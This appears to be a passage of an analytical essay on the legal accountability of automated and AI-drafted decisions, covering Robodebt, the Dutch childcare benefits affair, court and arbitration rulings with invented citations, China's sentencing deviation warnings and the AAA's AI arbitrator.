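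A strict requirement that explanations be faithful would allow fixed-rule software and scorecards with published weights. It would exclude rulings written by language models, at least until someone can show what produced them. It would not by itself ensure a fair result, because a faithfully explained decision can still be unlawful, as when a claim is refused because of the claimant's district.

Public justification would allow far more, including the kind of machine judge Volokh proposes. Public justification works well where the law permits only one answer. If an appeal arrived two months late and the law allows no exceptions, the rejection is correct even if the software flagged the appeal for a bad reason.

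Public justification is a much weaker check where the law leaves a choice. Suppose an agency may cancel a debt in cases of hardship, and it receives 500 borderline requests from people with foreign names and 500 from other people. The two groups are otherwise alike, but the software refuses 300 requests from the first group and 200 from the second. Because either answer was defensible in every case, the agency can give reasons for each refusal that an appeal tribunal would accept. All 500 appeals could fail, and nobody would notice the 100 extra refusals without comparing the groups or rerunning the requests with different names.

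Courts should require public justification in every case and test the system across many cases for influences that the stated reasons omit. When a system produces only a score, courts should require an explanation of the factors that actually determined it, because the person affected has been given no legal reasons to challenge. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" suggests the same requirement for solely automated decisions.

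An agency that uses a language model can rerun a claim with different facts and report what changes, even though it can't state the principles the model actually applied. The CJEU's suggestion about credit profiles is consistent with this approach. The agency would have to keep the exact version of the model and the file it processed until the time for appeal ended. If the supplier had already replaced that version, the agency could test only the new one, which might have produced a different decision.

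## Reported cases from agencies, courts and arbitration

A decision can be easy to explain and still be unlawful, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From July 2015 to November 2019, the scheme used software to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare and to demand the money back. Its central calculation was a simple division.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the software spread the income evenly over them. A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and lawfully draw benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Spreading her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights makes it appear that she earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits.

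The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. The table uses a simplified, invented rule that pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | $0 | $500 |
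| Benefit due on her averaged income | No claim | $50 |
| False debt | None | $450 |

She would receive a demand for 13 times $450, or $5,850, although she owed nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who claim benefits for part of a year have often just lost a job or found one, so the method was least reliable for many of the people whose records the agency checked.

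The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. The Australian Government's ministerial statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which must include people who never paid.

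The Robodebt scheme was already under heavy criticism by the end of 2016, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept it going for three more years. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action for $1.2 billion and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another $475 million.

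The royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The New Daily reports evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Schneider goes further in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, describing a scheme that people knew from the start was inconsistent with social security law.

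A clerk with a pocket calculator and the same instructions would also have divided $26,000 by 26 and produced the same false debt. Averaging was therefore a failure of policy rather than automation, and so was the decision to continue after the warnings. Automation made it easy to repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times without an officer asking an employer for the actual pay records. People who received a letter had to find payslips that were sometimes years old.

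Having an official sign every letter would have changed little if the official had to accept the averages. Officials also had legal advice available and ignored it. A better explanation might have helped more. If the agency had stated in the letter that it was assuming an income of $1,000 in each fortnight of the second half of the year, the woman could have seen at once what was wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair and Nevada's appeals

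In the Netherlands, the tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents over more than a decade to repay childcare benefits, often after treating them as fraudsters. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. An official manually checked the applications with the highest scores, without being told what had raised them. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory.

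Officials' policy was to read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share might have to repay the full amount. This policy determined how much families lost, while the score affected which families were examined. A model without nationality data would have spread the harm differently, but the families it selected would still have faced ruinous demands.

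Parents had access to human judges throughout, but for years this did not help them because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, though many have waited years for a full settlement.

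Nevada's system has drawn attention before any known failure. In 2024 the state agreed with Google on a tool that would analyse transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and draft rulings for a human referee to review. Officials hoped it would produce in minutes a draft that takes a person hours. This saves time only if the review is quick, and a factual mistake could be hard to undo because a court that hears a further appeal will usually accept the referee's findings of fact. If the draft says that a man resigned when he was dismissed, and the referee misses the error, the court may never look at the transcript.

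It is unclear how widely Nevada's referees have used the tool since then, and there appears to be no published count of how often they change its drafts, which would be the first figure to ask for.

### A South African judgment with 11 errors

In the best-documented court case, a divorced father in Johannesburg wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one, and an acting judge ruled that they should stay. In March 2026 the same judge refused the father permission to appeal and put the ruling into effect while he turned to a higher court. That second judgment cited cases that did not match their references and one case that did not exist.

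In *FJL v TGO*, decided on 31 July 2026, three judges of the High Court of South Africa heard an urgent appeal. Both sides agreed on a list of 11 discrepancies, which appear as 12 entries in the judgment's table. Some citations gave the right case name but led to an unrelated case. Some quotations mixed passages from different cases. The acting judge cited a non-existent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. He also attributed some of the wrong references to the mother's junior lawyer, who had not supplied any of them.

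Justice Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the Lubbe case. She made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself, and she thought it would be improper to ask him in private. The other two judges agreed on the result but declined to discuss AI.

Opperman based two arguments on section 34 of the South African constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing. She argued that invented cases and jumbled quotations are not law, because it is essential to law that others can find and check it. She also wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's rights if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine".

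The argument about machines has attracted more attention. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) calls the judge's opinion the leading judicial discussion in the common law world of judges delegating decisions to AI. But later courts need not follow it, because it is one judge's view of a situation she did not find to exist. The argument about verifiable law is more useful to a losing party, who can use a legal database to show that a case does not exist but can rarely show who or what decided the dispute. The same argument would also apply to a judge who made up a precedent without using software.

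The father's lawyer asked the court to consider the matter afresh under the real law, rather than arguing that the errors made the order void. Opperman did so and reached the same result as the acting judge, largely because she accepted that the father had created the crisis by stopping the fees. Opperman then referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. Acting judges are usually practising lawyers on temporary appointments, and the body that disciplines judges may have little practical power over them once the appointment ends.

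India's Supreme Court had applied a much stricter rule four weeks earlier. Opperman quotes its ruling of 2 July 2026, which set aside a company tribunal's decision and held that a decision is void if even "an iota" of fake material enters into it, whether or not the material affected the result. This simple rule gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it can harm a party who did nothing wrong. In the Johannesburg case, it would have cancelled an order that all three appeal judges thought correct, and the children might have faced another dispute about their school in the middle of the year.

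The South African solution seems better for the parties when an appeal court can decide the case again. The Indian rule makes more sense when the reviewing court can only let the decision stand or send it back.

### What judges have said about delegating decisions

Pakistan's Supreme Court gave its view of AI in April 2025, in a rent dispute that had been in litigation for more than seven years. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah cited such delays as a reason to welcome software that could speed up the courts. According to the newspaper Dawn, he also wrote that AI must never replace judicial decision-making. *SC seeks AI use to enhance efficiency* (Malik, 2025) reports that he asked two national bodies to prepare guidelines that would allow AI "only as a facilitative tool". Pakistan's trial judges were already using JudgeGPT.

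Shah wrote that AI cannot replicate the moral and emotional core of justice, but he added "at least today", which leaves open the possibility that a better machine could. He also argued from what litigants deserve, saying that the courts' legitimacy comes from the belief that a fellow human has listened and acted with conscience, a condition that even a better machine could not meet. The newspaper reports do not suggest that anyone in the rent dispute had used AI, so the court did not have to decide what happens to a ruling written by a machine.

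A man in Nevada sued a state judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI for her rulings in his family case. The US District Court for the District of Nevada permanently dismissed the lawsuit, *Phillips v. Parlade*, on 12 August 2026. An earlier order in the case records the allegation and refers to a recommendation to dismiss.

The obstacle was judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even wrongful or malicious ones. The plaintiff argued that a ruling made without human thought cannot be a judicial act. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes the court's answer that issuing a ruling "is clearly a normal judicial function". The court considered the kind of act and its connection to a pending case, not how the judge had arrived at the ruling.

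Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the court did not decide whether she had used it or whether such use is lawful. Immunity protects only the judge, and her ruling can still be appealed. The case means that litigants in a similar position can expect little from a claim for damages, so they have to seek a remedy through an appeal or a complaint about the judge's conduct.

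A federal trial judge told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI as an aid in a case about Texas election law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* quotes a federal appeals court's response in February 2026. The court was not certain that the interview concerned the case before it, but wrote that the public must not perceive that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

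A judge who had used the same tool and kept quiet would have avoided that remark. If courts care mainly about how AI use looks, judges have a reason to hide it, and the public learns about it only when something goes wrong.

### Warnings for unusual rulings in China

In China, software monitoring judges' decisions is a greater concern than judges delegating decisions to software. Some courts use software that compares a draft judgment with earlier ones. It extracts facts such as the offence, the sum involved and any previous convictions, finds past cases with similar facts and calculates the usual range of outcomes. If the draft falls outside that range, the judge receives a warning, which in some courts her superiors may also see. She can then change the draft or defend it.

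Suppose similar thefts have led to sentences of 8 to 14 months, and a judge drafts a sentence of 5 months because the thief returned the money before anyone noticed. She may be right, and the software may have no field for that fact. If she raises the sentence to 8 months, the warning disappears and nobody asks her to explain, but if she keeps it at 5, she has to write a justification for people who influence her career.

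The effect can build up over time. If judges play safe by staying well inside the usual range, the next year's range will be narrower. Each narrowing looks like an improvement in consistency, but sentences that were unremarkable before will start to produce warnings.

China's Supreme People's Court said in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but not replace them, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings. The same guidance encourages warnings about rulings that deviate from the norm. A system can therefore put pressure on a judge even when the decision is formally hers. Court administration tools can add to that pressure by imposing performance targets based on efficiency, as Satterthwaite notes in her summary of the UN Secretary-General's concerns.

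Similar-case searches are not harmful in themselves. A judge who wants to know how colleagues have sentenced similar thefts would benefit from the same software if she alone could see the result. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares the use of AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States and emphasises governance and local conditions, which fits this case. Chinese courts have added language models to their tools since 2022. There is little public evidence of how many courts still use deviation warnings, how often a warning leads a judge to change a ruling, or what happens to judges who refuse.

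### An annulled award in Quebec

Parties have more freedom in arbitration than in court because they agree to it and usually help choose the arbitrator. The award is final, and courts can annul it only on narrow grounds. A case from Montreal shows how the use of AI can provide such grounds.

Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for the period before its first client arrived. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the parties' agreement, Osman or its association had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, but the association did not do so until August 2024. An arbitrator heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was too late.

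On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. He first rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful. A court may not annul an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and in any case Quebec's Court of Appeal had accepted a similar notice requirement.

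The decisive problem was the arbitrator's sources. His own reasoning relied only on one academic article, three court judgments and one arbitration award, and all the other authorities appeared where he summarised the parties' arguments. Nobody could find the article, and the four decisions did not exist as cited. Their reference numbers mostly led to unrelated cases. The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil court requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the outcome.

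The evidence is stronger for the second of these conclusions than for the first. Five false references show that the arbitrator did not check them. But he could have decided for himself that the notice was about two and a half years late, which was not a difficult point, and then asked a language model to write the reasons. To explain why reasons matter, Sheehan quotes the Court of Appeal's observation that people who decide cases often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. On that view, an arbitrator who leaves the reasons to a machine has skipped part of the decision, even if he chose the result.

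Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants and get help with citations, and he said that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue. He also distinguished earlier Canadian cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that immigration officers use to view applications. Courts had rejected the challenges in those cases because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision, and the government said that the tool contained no decision-making algorithm.

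The parties had to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. The new arbitrator may well find that the notice was late, this time citing real authorities, although another arbitrator reached a different conclusion in a similar dispute. Osman has gained a proper decision but not necessarily any money, and both sides have lost most of a year. Sheehan could not have avoided this delay by deciding the claim himself, as Opperman did in Johannesburg, because a Quebec court may not review the merits of an award.

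Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* says this appears to be the first time a state court has annulled an award drafted by AI. It adds that the legal ground closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign awards. Courts elsewhere may therefore find the reasoning useful, though it does not bind them.

The law on human assistants offers a test for the use of AI that does not depend on finding fake citations. In 1999, Milo was an arbitrator's assistant in South Africa and wrote the first draft of an award after hearing the arbitrator's views. The losing party found out from the bill and went to court. The Supreme Court of Appeal sided with the arbitrator, partly because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. It said the final question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in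 deciding the issues". An arbitrator who forms a view, directs a language model to draft it and then revises the text might pass this test, but one who asks the model for the answer would probably fail.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The Montreal arbitrator apparently used AI without telling anyone, but the American Arbitration Association (AAA) now offers it openly. On 3 November 2025, the association and its international division launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties must opt in, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG.

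A case goes through the following steps, which Milo and a one-page guide from AAA-ICDR describe.

1. The parties submit their arguments and documents.
2. The software summarises each side's submissions.
3. The parties check the summaries for accuracy.
4. The software sorts the claims, analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
5. A human arbitrator trained by the AAA reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues the award.

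The third step deals with omissions in AI summaries, which a reader who has not studied the file cannot see. The builder will notice if the summary omits the email in which the owner approved the extra work, and the owner will notice if it omits the photographs of the cracks, because both know the documents and have money at stake. This safeguard would work less well for a benefits claimant without a lawyer, who may not know which sentence in her doctor's letter matters.

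Consent also changes the legal position. The Quebec court reasoned that parties are entitled to a decision by the arbitrator they chose. Parties who opt in to the AAA's service have chosen to have a machine draft the decision and a human review it. If the reviewer signed the draft without reading it, the losing side could argue that the AAA had not followed the agreed procedure, which is the ground on which the Montreal award was set aside.

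The agreement has to be voluntary, and in construction it may not always be. A small subcontractor that depends on one large builder for most of its work might find it hard to refuse. The risk is still lower than in a dispute between a person and a state agency, because both sides are businesses and either can decline the service.

The AAA projects time savings starting at around 20 to 25 per cent and cost reductions starting at around 35 per cent, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. A year after the launch, the association does not appear to have published how many parties have used the service, how long their cases took or how often the human arbitrators changed a draft. If the arbitrators changed the outcome in one case in ten, that would suggest that they were really reviewing the drafts and that the drafts needed review. A rate near zero would not by itself show that anyone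 had reviewed the drafts carefully.

### Failures that leave a trace

The Johannesburg and Montreal cases were discovered because somebody looked up a citation. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious errors, and in most cases nobody could. Opperman searched for rulings from the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had left the reasoning or the outcome to AI, and found none. But a judge who had done so would have little reason to mention it in the judgment.

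The number of reported cases can fall while the practice spreads. Suppose judges leave 500 rulings a year to a model that invents a precedent in one ruling out of ten, which produces 50 rulings with a fake case. Three years later, they leave 2,000 rulings a year to a better model that does so in one out of a hundred, which produces 20. Someone counting reported cases would conclude that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although four times as many people had received a ruling that no judge had thought through.

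The count also depends on who the parties are. The father in Johannesburg could afford senior lawyers, who found the discrepancies shortly before the hearing. Most people who received a Robodebt letter had no lawyer, and it took more than four years to stop the scheme even though the same error affected hundreds of thousands of debts. An error that occurs once, in the case of someone who does not appeal, will probably never appear in a law report.

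Reported cases are much better evidence of how things go wrong, and of which remedies work, than of how often things go wrong. They show that a false debt can come from a policy that no reviewer had the power to reject, and that courts will annul a decision for citing invented authorities even without proof of how the text was written. To find an error rate, a court system would have to look at rulings that nobody has complained about. Software could check every citation in 5,000 randomly chosen judgments at little cost. This would show how common invented cases are, but not how many judges had let a model decide. To find that out, a court would need records of what each judge asked the model and when, such as the internal logs that Brazil's courts must now keep.
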